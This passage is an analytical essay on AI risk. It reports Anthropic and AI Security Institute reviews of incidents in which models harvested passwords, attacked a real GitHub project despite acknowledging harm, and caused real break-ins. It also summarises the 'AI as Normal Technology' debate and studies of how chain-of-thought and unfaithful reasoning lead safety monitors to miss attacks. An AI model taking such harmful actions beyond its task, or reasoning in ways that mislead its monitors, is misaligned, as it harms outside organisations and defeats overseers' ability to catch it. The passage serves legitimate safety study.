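These models were competent enough to pursue a task for 10 to 34 hours, and their poor handling of evidence made them more dangerous. Kempt and Lavie describe a similar case, in which a machine does harm through single-minded attention to its task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide anything. The incidents are therefore not evidence that models seek power for themselves, although collecting other people's passwords to finish an exercise is a small example of gaining power as a means to another goal.

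Better reasoning about the evidence might have prevented some of this, but probably not all. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes an October review, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, of a separate incident. The institute found that Mythos 5 carried on even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that it often acknowledged the possible harm. When Anthropic replayed that incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. This difference suggests that training matters a great deal. Anthropic's replica of the September case supports the same conclusion, since Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%.

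### AI as normal technology

People can doubt that AI will take over without thinking that machines reason badly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without anyone treating them as a separate species. They also distinguish capability from power, a distinction Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over what a machine does, however capable it is.

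"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls catastrophic misalignment (disaster from an advanced AI acting against its developer's or user's intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. An asteroid posed this kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question.

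Their main reason for optimism is the way organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside the system and use other AI to help. They would put most of the effort into defences that work whatever the source of an attack, such as better computer security.

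The incidents at Anthropic support part of this view. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. The repository removed the malicious software within an hour, and the 15 computers that installed it probably all belonged to security companies that check new software in isolation. Defences built to stop ordinary criminals therefore contained much of the damage, though the model still got into one security company's database.

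But the incidents also count against the claim that early, harmless tests catch bad systems. The tests themselves caused the harm this time. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, report that he accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been slow but argues that its risks are unusual because even developers do not know what abilities will emerge. They answer that restricting powerful models would gain only a few months, since freely available ones soon catch up, and that governments should instead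 strengthen society's defences. They concede that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. This is a reasonable answer to the threat from criminals and hostile states, but it barely addresses the danger of a system that acts against its developer's wishes.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually, at least at first, without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right. Slow adoption gives people time to find problems, but it does not determine how serious the problems are.

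### Present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what people will do with AI, from terrorism to business practices that increase inequality, than about what AI might do by itself. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied that talk of hypothetical future minds distracts from harms that companies are already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the use of people's work without permission and the concentration of power in a few hands.

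Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how governments and funders divide their time and money, which probably matters more to the critics.

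Guarding against a superintelligence and guarding against abuse by people sometimes require opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the first means putting AI under central control, while the second means spreading power, often by making AI more widely available. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely will see central control as having serious drawbacks and little benefit. Other measures, such as secure test environments and prompt reporting of incidents, help with both. The 2026 break-ins harmed real organisations and also showed how a more capable model might go wrong.

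### Reading a model's reasoning

Some kinds of machine reasoning could make oversight easier. Kempt and Lavie point out that when a model produces only a finished answer, a safety filter can do little more than block it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a second model can check the steps as they appear, and the first can correct itself before answering.

Anthropic tested a language model as a monitor on the records of its incidents. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not identified the harm in its written reasoning. In the Mythos 5 case, the chain of thought instead made detection less likely, because it led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% after the researchers removed the chain of thought.

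This can happen even when a chain of thought is faithful, meaning it shows what led to the model's actions. If the model reasons its way into a false belief, a faithful record of that reasoning will still mislead a monitor that accepts the belief. One remedy would be to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have someone investigate anything flagged in either run.

Unfaithful reasoning would be harder to deal with, and the tests with hints showed that models sometimes leave out what influenced their answers. Anthropic found weak signs of this in Mythos 5. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. The researchers also used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model had written about a simulation, these descriptions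 suggested that the network was registering something real. Anthropic does not treat this as decisive, because the tool can produce false descriptions.

Readable reasoning may also become less common. Kempt and Lavie cite evidence that models can do some of their work while writing meaningless filler and develop shortcuts that people cannot follow. Monitors would then have to rely almost entirely on the models' actions, which were enough to flag Mythos 5 but probably not the research model.
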